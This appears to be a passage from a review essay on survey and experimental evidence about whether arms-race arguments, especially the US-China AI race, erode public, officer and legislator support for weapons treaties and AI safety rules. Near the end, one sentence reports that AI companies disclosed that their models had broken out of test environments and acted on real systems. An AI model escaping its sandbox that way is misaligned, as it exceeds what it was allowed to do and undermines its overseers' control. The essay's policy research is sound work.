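In 2010 Wallace gave 6,101 people different descriptions of the law. Approval of torture was eight points lower when the rules were precise than when they were vague, and five points lower when a third party had more power to enforce them. Whether the rules were binding made no difference. Precise rules lowered approval by nine points among conservatives and four among liberals. If people react to weapons rules in the same way, a detailed rule with an outside inspector should keep more support than a vague pledge, even one that is legally binding.

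Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, found that Americans' views on the treatment of prisoners depend on how the enemy behaves, especially among people who believed that the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners humanely. Chu infers that people understand the law as a promise conditional on reciprocity. A survey experiment in Chilton (2015) gave qualified support to the related idea that democracies may follow the laws of war when they expect the other side to do so.

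Wallace and Chu disagree about how the law and the enemy's conduct combine. Wallace found that learning about the law restrains people most when the enemy commits abuses, which implies that people who know the law react less to those abuses than people who don't. Chu found that people who thought the law bound their country reacted more. This may be because Wallace randomly chose who learned about the law, while the people Chu compared may have differed in ways other than their belief about it. Wallace also asked only about torture for information, and Chu asked about the treatment of prisoners in general.

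Chu also suggests that earlier studies found no reciprocity because their control groups read nothing about the enemy's behaviour and filled the gap with their own assumptions. If most people already assume that the enemy mistreats prisoners, telling half of them so will change little, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the enemy's conduct doesn't matter. The same can happen in experiments on arms races. If people who read nothing about China already assume that it is building autonomous weapons, the experiment will understate how much such news matters. A better design would tell one group that the rival is building the weapon and another that it isn't.

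Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Individuals or Issues?*, compared reactions to broken agreements on different issues. They surveyed 1,851 Americans and 1,850 Germans in February 2018. Respondents read about a country that had agreed five years earlier to cooperate on one of eight issues, including torture, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and trade. A randomly chosen group also read that the country had recently broken the agreement. The others were not told whether it had complied, so they may have made their own assumptions, as Chu describes. Everyone then said whether their own government should end the cooperation and whether it should do what the other country had done, such as torturing prisoners or developing nuclear weapons.

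The two questions distinguish ending an agreement from abandoning one's own restraint, which most studies do not separate. Respondents' willingness to end an agreement after a breach varied little between issues, but their willingness to copy the breach varied more. They were most willing to copy breaches involving tariffs or investment barriers. Their willingness was slightly higher for nuclear weapons than for torture, and about the same for biological and chemical weapons as for torture. Breaches of weapons agreements involve both reciprocity and race reasoning, because a country that secretly develops a nuclear weapon has both broken its word and improved its capability.

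Rules can also lose support because nobody mentions them. UMass Amherst describes research in which Americans became more willing to accept war crimes when the scenario left out the Geneva Conventions. "Norms matter when they are invoked," said Montgomery, one of the researchers. An adviser who talks only about the rival may therefore weaken support for a legal limit without arguing against it. Surveys in countries with recent or continuing wars fit this pattern, though they show only a correlation. *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* reports that people exposed to the laws of war were less supportive of abuses, especially the abuse of prisoners.

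People show some restraint in choosing weapons without being reminded to. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about military strikes that varied randomly in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths affected their choices most, but they also cared about the type of weapon. They preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that was more effective or killed fewer people. A claim that a forbidden weapon would give their side an advantage therefore has to overcome people's dislike of the weapon.

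### Arguments against the nuclear ban treaty

The American public largely favoured disarmament, but the American government set out to discredit the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested whether that campaign could work in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. Their national survey experiment with 1,219 Americans compared the effects of official criticism with those of group cues, which tell people what others think of the treaty.

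Both kinds of message shifted opinion against the treaty. Official arguments that the treaty was bad for security or had institutional flaws raised opposition the most. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reran the analysis and got the same main result. They also found that women's support for it responded more to the security messages and men's to the institutional ones.

The messages turned Americans against a particular treaty to ban nuclear weapons but hardly changed their dislike of the weapons themselves. Steady support for a general goal can therefore hide falling support for a specific rule. This makes the unchanged support for "global cooperation" in the experiment on autonomous weapons less reassuring, because a specific treaty with costs and critics might have lost support.

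The treaty is also hard to classify as a mutual limit. It is open to every country, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the United States would accept a one-sided limit if it joined alone. Some respondents may have rejected the treaty for that reason while still favouring disarmament by everyone at once.

The same three researchers found much firmer support in Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, report that about 75% of the 1,333 people they surveyed wanted Japan to sign and ratify the treaty, while 17.7% opposed it and 7.3% were undecided. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure could turn the Japanese public against it. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for protection but has none of its own, and it is the only country to have suffered atomic bombing. A security argument may work best on people who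 have thought little about a limit, or whose country would have to give up the weapon.

These messages argued that a treaty would make the country less safe, which is a broader claim than the arms race framing that a rival will win if the country signs. The experiments show that security arguments can weaken support for a legal limit, but not that arms race framings do.

### Citizens and the limits nobody asked them about

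The evidence is clearest on building weapons, because DiGiuseppe and colleagues randomly assigned news about other countries and found that it raised support for the weapons. On mutual limits, the same news did not change support for cooperation in general, but security arguments reduced Americans' support for one particular treaty. The weapons experiments did not test one-sided safety limits, such as whether people told that a rival was ahead would want their own armed forces to test less or drop a rule on human control. A 2018 experiment on messages about an AI arms race came closer to that question.

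The respondents in these experiments were ordinary citizens, most of them American. Horowitz thinks many people have no firm opinion on autonomous weapons, which helps explain why a few sentences can change their answers. Generals and defence ministers have usually formed a view already, and in Carpenter's survey the military was among the groups most opposed to the weapons. Senior officers could therefore be harder to sway than these respondents, though a firm view in favour of the weapons would be just as hard to change.

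Citizens' opinions can still affect decisions. Allison and colleagues cite one experiment in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and another in which public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. An arms race framing might therefore weaken a limit by persuading voters, even if it never persuaded the officials responsible for the limit.

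## Tests of the AI race argument against safety rules

Evidence on the AI race argument comes mainly from an early experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe and from many polls in which Americans weigh safety against the US lead over China.

### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe describe their test in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 of their American respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group then went straight to the questions. The other respondents first read one of three short news articles:

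- a "stay ahead" article, in which a senior National Security Council official backed heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China
- a "risk" article, which warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely and quoted Elon Musk
- a "common humanity" article, which gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The experiment therefore measured support for building military AI and for mutual limits, but not for one-sided limits.

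On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The "stay ahead" and "common humanity" articles barely changed their answers. The risk article lowered agreement with military investment by a reported 27% but had no clear effect on support for cooperation.

The 27% figure most likely means 0.27 of a point on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of the distance between a neutral answer and mild agreement, rather than a drop of 27 percentage points in the share of people who wanted the investment. Zhang and Dafoe scored other attitudes in the survey on five-point scales and gave the differences in fractions of a point.

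The effect may also be fragile, because the article that quoted Hawking gave the same warning about war and had no such effect. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons, and at least one would look statistically significant about a quarter of the time even if no article had any influence.

The weak result for the "stay ahead" article is poor evidence that race framing has no effect, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and the statement about investment then reminded everyone of the danger of falling behind China. In effect, Zhang and Dafoe compared a race framing with a longer one. With about 500 people in each group, they would also often have missed an effect much smaller than a quarter of a point.

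Their clearest finding is that the two preferences were nearly unrelated. The correlation between the answers was -0.05, where -1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. According to the study's *Additional data analysis results*, it was -0.06 in the control group and -0.12 among those who read the risk article. Zhang and Dafoe think the risk article made people more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A poll that finds support for military AI is therefore almost no evidence about support for cooperation.

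The experiment is dated because it took place four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each respondent rated either American or Chinese AI research, and 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about Chinese research. By June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Most experts put the United States ahead, but the public may already hold the belief that a race speech is meant to create. In that case, even a well-designed experiment today would find that repeating the message has only a small effect.

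### Experiments since then

The randomised studies of 2025 and 2026 tested related questions. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that news of other countries' weapons had no detectable effect on support for global cooperation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared proposed rules whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature mattered. People in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation. On average, they also preferred international rules to national ones, for AI in warfare as well as in workplaces and policing.

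The preference for international rules is good evidence that people like mutual limits in principle. But the experiment did not pair these rules with news about a rival, so it can't show whether people would still prefer them after a warning that China is catching up.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Voters in both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, Republicans were roughly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation of AI, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly inclined to vote against them.

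In the same survey of almost 6,200 Americans, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a statement by David Sacks, shown without his name, that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape. The rest did neither. The experiment did not test whether this argument affects how voters judge candidates, for instance by showing some of them Sacks's statement first.

### Polls that make people choose

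Large majorities of Americans choose safety when the only stated drawback is slower AI development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development at the expense of those rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% would not.

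Neither question mentioned a rival, and results vary more when pollsters name one. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. But that option mentioned no drawback, so people could choose it without accepting that China might take the lead.

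Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose the AI lead to China. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

A Politico poll five months later found less agreement. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Some people evidently take the danger seriously and still think slowing down alone would be worse.

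The polling closest to a test of the race argument dates from 2024 or earlier. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred limits on rapid AI development in the United States, then asked them again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%.

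This result is direct evidence that a race argument can weaken support for a one-sided limit. It has the same weakness as Gallup's repeated question about weapons, and no control group answered twice without hearing about China. Half still wanted limits after hearing the argument.

| Poll | Cost or rival mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for safety standards, 9% against |
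| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% for keeping rules, 9% for speed |
| Balara, December 2025 | Speed keeps the country ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possible loss of the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier | Threat of Chinese leadership, raised beforehand | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |
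| Goddard, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Support for safety seems to shrink as the consequences of falling behind become more explicit. But the polls also asked about different policies, with Quinnipiac asking about standards for companies and Politico about slowing down, which is a bigger sacrifice. The two polls came out in the same month, so the different questions are more likely to explain the gap than a change in public opinion.

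### What the questions leave open

Survey respondents who are told that the country might fall behind have to judge how likely that is. Suppose a voter thinks losing the lead would do twice as much harm as the safety rules would do good. She should accept the rules if she puts the chance of losing the lead at 30%, and reject them if she puts it at 70%. If a pollster told her the lead would certainly be lost, she might answer differently even though her values hadn't changed. Zhang and Dafoe's statement on cooperation came closer to presenting a loss as certain, since it referred to giving up some American advantages, and people still weakly agreed with it.

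Also, if only 12% of voters believe the United States is ahead, most of those asked about ceding its lead doubt that it has one. An official who has seen evidence of a narrow American lead would be weighing the loss of something they have reason to believe exists.

Some survey questions leave it unclear whether a limit would also apply to other countries. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The question didn't mention other countries, so some respondents may have imagined a worldwide pause and others a pause by American companies while China continued.

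Some people in the focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 responded to the race argument by moving from a one-sided limit to a mutual one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes conservative men who worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. A focus group can't show how common this view is.

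People can support an agreement while doubting that it would work. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate at between 40% and 48%, depending on the problem.

### Sponsors and parties

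Groups that commission polls choose the answer options as well as the topic. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach to AI, commissioned a poll that TIME reported on. In both parties, 75% of respondents preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents who chose it were also choosing to keep those tools from rivals.

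Two years later, the institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21% (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Standards were the moderate choice in both pairs, which probably increased support for them.

Poll wording can also present a mutual limit as a win over the rival. For example, ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, asked Republican voters about President Trump sitting down with China to "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". Some people may support this but reject a treaty with the same terms. Another question offered two kinds of government safety review or "neither". Only 9% chose "neither", but there was no option for lighter regulation.

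Gallup's partner in the survey where 80% put rules before speed was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership. Because the result doesn't suit the sponsor, it is more convincing than a similar one from a group that campaigns for regulation. Sponsors alone are also unlikely to have produced the majorities for safety, since Fox News and Quinnipiac found them too.

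Headlines can make compatible poll results look contradictory. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interpreted this as resounding agreement that AI is a contest the country must win. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) described a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology.

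Both can be true, because neither question made people give up one for the other. Pew's figures fit them as well: 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Together these make 77%, close to RAND's figure, but counting only the stronger answers makes leadership look like a minority concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in September 2026 slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 said so about keeping AI under human control.

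Republicans and Democrats differ more on the importance of leading in AI than on keeping safety rules. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said leading was extremely or very important. In Gallup's, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favoured keeping safety rules. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) likewise found the parties close on human control of AI and further apart on competing with other countries. A Republican official who cites China in opposing a safety rule is therefore appealing to a real concern among Republican voters, but most of those voters still favour keeping safety rules.

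### What a poll can show and what an experiment can

A forced-choice poll shows how many people put safety first given the tradeoff in the question, and how this differs between parties. It can't show whether the race argument changed anyone's mind, because everyone gets the same question. A majority may favor safety even if the race argument has already greatly reduced support for safety rules. An experiment can measure that reduction, but a legislator can't tell from a change of a quarter of a point on a scale whether a rule still has a majority.

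Researchers could combine the two in a forced-choice question about keeping or dropping a testing rule, randomly varying the information respondents read. One group would read only that the rule slows development. Another would read that China would probably take the lead, and a third that China would keep the same rule. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the rival, and comparing the second and third would test whether reciprocity restores support.

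### Paying for the rivalry

Safety rules take money as well as time, so it matters whether rivalry makes people more willing to bear economic costs. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found that people became more willing to do so when they faced technological competition with an adversary. The evidence comes from Taiwan, which has leverage through its semiconductor industry and faces a military threat from China. That willingness could support spending on safety tests as well as on faster AI development, and the finding doesn't show which people would choose.

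Americans seem less willing to make economic sacrifices for a broad break with China. American Compass found that they preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 66% to 12%. Even respondents it classed as China hawks preferred cooperation, by 55% to 24%. Most were still sceptical about sharing technology, so support for economic sacrifice in the rivalry may be limited to a few sensitive products.

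Export controls could protect a country's lead in AI without relaxing its safety rules. In the March 2025 poll by Change Research, Swartz reports, majorities wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and majorities also wanted to slow China's AI development. In the 2024 poll in TIME, 63% supported making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries. Wanting both stricter rules and a slower rival is consistent with Armstrong's model, in which a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. The polls don't show whether export controls widen the gap in practice or provoke the rival to work harder.

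## Surveys and experiments with officials, officers and legislators

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the critics' claim directly. A researcher would recruit a few hundred decision makers, tell a random half of them that China had nearly caught up in AI, and ask all of them whether they would keep a testing rule that slows their own side down.

Two studies come close to testing whether arms race framings weaken elite support for safety constraints. In one, American officers rated their trust in military AI that another country had also adopted. In the other, state legislators received emails about AI, some of which mentioned competition with China. Other researchers have surveyed officials without mentioning a rival, so their results show what officials want but not how a race argument affects them.

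### Why the obvious experiment is missing

Few people count as elites, and most of them ignore surveys. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed all 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, and only 129 offices (about 2%) completed the survey. At that rate, a survey of all 535 members of Congress would get about ten replies.

Even large effects are hard to detect in samples this small. Suppose the researchers had told half of the 129 offices about China's progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, they would have needed a gap of about 25 points in support for a safety rule between the two halves. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, public support for limits fell by 16 points after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. An experiment with 129 legislators would miss a drop of that size more often than not.

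Officials are also less likely than ordinary citizens to learn something new from a paragraph about Chinese AI. A member of an intelligence committee may already know the claim or know that it is wrong. Officials who have heard about China for years resemble the control group in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, who read about an AI arms race before answering any questions. Some officials may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they would drop a legally required test.

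Researchers can get more from a small group by asking each person to judge many cases instead of one.

### Officers and a weapon that others have too

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this approach in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach the senior officers from whom the armed forces choose generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

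Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko described nine versions of the technology to each officer, who rated each one from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy and autonomy, the number of civilians it would kill, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it (China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

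Officers did not trust the technology more when China or Russia had it too, although Lushenko had expected them to, as talk of an AI arms race would suggest. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and average trust was about 0.65 whichever country he named.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest rather than lowest number of civilian deaths | −0.31 |
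| Maximum rather than moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation rather than none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy rather than some human control | −0.09 |
| High rather than medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| China or Russia rather than Saudi Arabia as the other adopter | None detected |

International regulation raised trust by more than an extra contribution to winning did. American regulation worked almost as well, with average trust of 0.66 against 0.67. Officers seemed to care little that American rules limit only one side while international rules might bind the enemy too. A lack of oversight lowered their trust even when they read that China or Russia was adopting the technology.

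A few officers commented on the rival. Contrary to what race reasoning predicts, some felt less confident in a technology that adversaries also used. One pointed out that if China had adopted the technology, China might also have developed counters to it.

These results count against the idea that officers see rules as a nuisance once an enemy is near. But Lushenko measured trust, which he defines as a decision to use a technology because it will reliably perform as expected, and not support for a limit. An officer could trust a regulated weapon more and still want to scrap the regulation if it delayed the weapon by two years. Regulation caused no delay in Lushenko's scenarios, because the army already had the technology in every version.

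Officers may also like oversight for reasons that have little to do with safety. Those who endorsed congressional approval of military AI tended to trust the technology more, although this link was statistically weak and did not come from a randomised comparison. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, officers might want oversight most when an accident would end their careers, and want it less in a crisis where falling behind would end them.

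Lushenko found no effect from China or Russia having the technology, which is harder to interpret. Every officer imagined a war with a peer adversary, and in every version some other country had the technology. The study therefore compared a Chinese programme with, say, a French one, rather than a rival's progress with no progress. That makes the result compatible with the experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, in which news of either rivals' or allies' weapons raised public support for building them. People may care that another country has the weapon, whichever country it is.

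The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The officers gave just over 800 ratings, so each of the six countries appeared in roughly 140 of them. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as that of oversight, but could have missed one that was half as large.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the study to nearly 500 cadets training at American universities to become officers. They trusted AI weapons more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate weapons, particularly when those weapons contributed most to the mission. People who argue from an arms race ask for a similar trade, accepting more errors for a better chance of winning. The cadets' willingness may reflect their generation or the fact that they had not yet commanded anyone in war. If inexperience explains it, they may become more cautious as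 they rise in rank, but if the difference is generational, the senior officers of the 2040s may be easier to persuade with race arguments than today's.

### The China story in a legislator's inbox

In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages inviting them to a webinar on AI. Some messages gave expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story about a subject such as growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only basic information about the think tank.

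Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. The stories raised engagement by about 30% relative to the control message, and expert information did about as well. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators in the control group had engaged, about 130 of every 1,000 in the story group would have.

Messages about economics and geopolitics did no better than messages about social and ethical effects, among Republicans or Democrats. A story about China could get a legislator's attention, but so could a story about a man wrongly jailed. This is evidence against the view that rivalry appeals to politicians more than other concerns do, at least for state legislators a year before ChatGPT's release. Members of Congress may be more interested in China because they deal with foreign policy.

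Opening an email about China is weak evidence of how a legislator would decide on AI safety. The legislator might want to fund research, restrict exports or regulate AI before an accident gives someone else the advantage. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators in both parties use the race to justify very different policies. Andy Barr, a Republican representative from Kentucky, warned that the United States was close to losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power stations. A legislator could accept that argument about electricity without weakening any safety tests.

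### What security practitioners say they want

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on military and security policy between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. The group included retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence officials.

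When these respondents ranked the dangers of AI to American security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Yet more than half backed every red line on the list they were given, which suggests that a sense of threat is not enough to turn officials against limits.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
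| AI must not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support was highest for a red line against AI control of nuclear launch decisions, which would not require the armed forces to give anything up because American policy already keeps those decisions away from AI. Support was 40 points lower for a red line on lethal autonomy, a capability that several militaries are pursuing. Respondents chose from a list without being told that a rival might cross the same line. Some may have had in mind a rule for everyone, and others a rule that the United States would keep whatever its rivals did.

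The practitioners' top concern about the military use of AI was that it would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could control. Their second was lethal systems that act without human authorisation. Their concern about rivalry, that adversaries' AI would erode American technological superiority, came third.

#### Speed, safety and acceptable risk

The balance between speed and safety divided them much more evenly than the red lines did.

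| Preferred balance | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the responses as slightly skewed toward caution. 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed, a difference of about three people. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where far more people felt strongly about safety than about speed.

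The practitioners also gave the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. The limit was below 1% for 35% of them and 20% or more for 12%, while 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. At a person's limit p, the expected harm equals the expected benefit, so p × harm = (1 − p) × benefit. This implies that they consider a catastrophe (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as leadership is good, which is more than 99 times for a limit below 1% and four times for a limit of 20%.

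In Roussel and colleagues' model of two evenly matched states, both pause once a disaster is 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The ratios for the 35% are far above that threshold and those for the 12% are below it, so experienced officials could agree on every fact about a rival and still disagree about whether to race. The calculation is rough because people rarely give consistent answers about small probabilities, and because losing to China might be worse than only going without the benefits of leadership.

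Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each respondent's limit with the respondent's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2050. Of the 56 who gave figures for both, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. Yet only about a third of all respondents put safety ahead of speed. Some may doubt that slowing down alone would reduce the risk, as the respondents in Politico's poll seemed to.

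#### Agreements they want but doubt

Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, 10% opposed this and 17% were unsure. Most of the others gave conditional support, with some worrying about enforcement and some wanting non-binding norms first.

But when these practitioners rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, and fewer than half considered it effective. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation highly. A country can do testing alone, so they had more confidence in a unilateral measure than in one that requires other countries to cooperate. An arms race argument might therefore weaken their support for treaties, which they already doubted, more than their support for testing.

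Domestic rules also had strong support in the survey's optional cybersecurity section. Of the 42 people who answered it, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard, and 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reached advanced hacking abilities. Most of the respondents were cybersecurity experts, who are familiar with attacks by adversaries.

#### Who chose to answer

The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. It invited 350 people and offered $150 for completing the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes. It acknowledges that people who think AI is an important policy issue were probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI systems, supported the work, and people who share that organization's concerns may have been more willing to take part.

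A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the bias from who chooses to take part, although the foreword suggests that a sample of over 100 guards against bias in either direction.

Some of the results could survive a good deal of self-selection. If all 111 respondents answered the question on nuclear use, about 107 wanted humans to decide. That view would still have a majority among the 350 people invited even if only three in ten non-respondents shared it. The result on lethal autonomy is much more fragile. About 62 respondents favoured that red line, and it would lose its majority if only 46% of non-respondents agreed.

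The survey closed on 15 July. Later that month, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted on real systems, so practitioners who answered in May might be more cautious now.

### State legislators, local officials and students in Beijing

In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of 129 state legislative offices, support shrank as the proposed limit became more specific. Of the respondents, 96% favoured careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating straight away than to wait. Legislators were also asked whether the benefits of innovation were tremendous and the risks manageable, or whether social and ethical risks were a major concern. The second view drew 73%, including 70% of Republicans. But only 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

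That last figure comes closest to measuring support for a one-sided safety limit, and it was below a majority even without any mention of a rival. As with the nuclear ban treaty, support for the general goal was much firmer than support for a particular rule.

The parties differed more over the form of regulation than over the danger. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred softer oversight, and 8% preferred to let industry regulate itself. Republican legislators also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups to listen to on AI. Republicans would therefore probably be more receptive to a technology executive's warning about China.

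The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of House and Senate staff wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules instead of a single federal mandate. The finding bears on safety only indirectly, since either arrangement could be strict or loose.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

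The rise suggests that seeing AI become more powerful can make officials want more limits, which conflicts with the simple version of the race argument. But these officials had seen an American company's progress, not a rival's. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events in those months may also have influenced them.

Of these officials, 26% answered "don't know" on whether AI would affect international conflicts, and 24% did so on the chance of a war between great powers, the highest rates of uncertainty in the survey. More than half also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials may therefore be as easy to sway about China as Horowitz found citizens to be about autonomous weapons. However, most do not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

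Surveys of elites outside the United States are scarcer. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) surveyed 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking, many of whose graduates go on to positions of influence. Of these students, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. When asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 61% disagreed and 26% agreed.

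The students were less willing to stop, with 43% against and 35% in favour of pausing large AI systems worldwide for at least six months. Optimism is a likelier reason for their opposition than fear of falling behind the United States, since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. A worldwide pause would bind everyone, so it would not obviously raise that fear.

Corvino and Li paid the students through their WeChat accounts, so students who worried about being identified might have given answers that matched government policy, which supports regulation and cooperation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. Support for mutual limits is therefore weaker in the two countries that matter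 most to an AI race than the average suggests.

### Whether the public can stand in for its leaders

Guntermann and Lenz's recheck of Kertzer's comparison is one reason not to assume that elites and citizens react alike to the same experiment. Another is evidence that elites may start from a different position on AI.

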